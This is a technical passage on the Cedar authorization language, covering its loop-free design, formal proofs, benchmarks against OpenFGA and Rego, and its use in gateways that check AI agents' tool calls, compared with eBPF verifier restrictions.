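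The absence of loops in Cedar policies also helps the solver avoid reporting false problems. In Cedar, teams can belong to other teams, but never in a circle. Without a rule stating this, the solver might report a problem in which team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. Adding the rule for all teams would make the questions undecidable, but a policy without loops can refer to only a limited number of teams, so Cedar adds the rule just for those.

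Users have asked for Cedar policies to be able to express more. Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023), proposed that July, would have let a policy require that all port numbers in a request be at least 8000. Amazon's older policy language has similar operators. Such operators always stop, because they only go through a finite set. Cedar's developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 and then revised it to make it easier to analyze. They rejected it in May 2024 because even the revised version could not be analyzed reliably. Allowing comparisons only with constants would still have covered the port rule, but the developers doubted that the operators would then be useful enough. An application can check the ports itself and pass Cedar a yes or no, but then the solver can't detect a mistake in that check.

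### Cedar's proofs and speed

Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, among other things, that a forbidding policy always overrides a permitting one and that Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. Customers run a separate version written in Rust. The developers compare the two on many random inputs, and these comparisons had exposed nearly two dozen bugs by 2024.

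*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extended the proofs to the analysis. If the analysis reports that two sets of policies are equivalent, they are, and if it reports a difference, the example it gives is real. Both results assume that the solver works correctly. The proofs took 505 hours. On eight example applications, the solver typically needed less than 40 milliseconds per question, and the analysis found possible mistakes in three of them. Adding dates and durations to Cedar later took 26 working days in the main model and another 8 in the analysis.

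Cutler and colleagues also compared Cedar's speed with that of two other policy languages, OpenFGA and Rego. The table gives the median time per decision for a document-sharing application.

| | 5 users, groups, documents and folders | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 µs | 5 µs |
| OpenFGA | 89 µs | 219 µs |
| Rego | 76 µs | 676 µs |

Across three applications, Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. Cedar's lack of loops explains only part of the difference. Cedar has built-in support for nested groups, while the Rego policies had to include code to search for memberships. OpenFGA ran with a data store that its developers intend mainly for debugging. Rego can also express recursive searches that Cedar can't.

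Amazon now uses Cedar to control AI agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against Cedar policies, so the agent can write programs in any language. An administrator can describe a rule in English and have a model translate it into Cedar. The analysis then flags policies that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions. AWS reports that this feedback makes the generated policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

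### Why some restrictions lasted

Linux dropped its ban on loops, while Cedar excludes even some operators that always terminate. The likely reason is that the two restrictions served different purposes. The Linux ban was meant to ensure that programs end, which a counter or a timer can also do. Cedar's restriction was meant to produce formulas that a solver can handle, which a timer can't do. If a designer bans recursion in an agent's action language only to prevent endless programs, there will probably be similar pressure to relax the ban, because agents also need to wait and search, and their harness needs a timeout anyway.

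Every extension of a language also adds cases that its checker must handle correctly. Cedar is small enough that its developers could update their proofs for each new feature within weeks. The eBPF verifier has to handle programs compiled from C that interact with many parts of the kernel, and researchers keep finding errors in the verifier. An agent's language would need a connection to every tool the agent uses, so its checker could easily become complex too.

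These comparisons have limits. All four languages found users, and languages too restrictive to attract any leave little record. Each of the four is used for a narrow job, and its users can turn to a general-purpose language for everything else. People wrote most of the programs and had time to learn the workarounds, whereas an agent may have to write a new program for every task.

When the eBPF verifier rejects a program, its error message marks where the analysis stopped, which may be far from the actual mistake. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) tested a tool that locates the mistake more precisely. With the tool, a model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs on the first try, compared with 22 without it.
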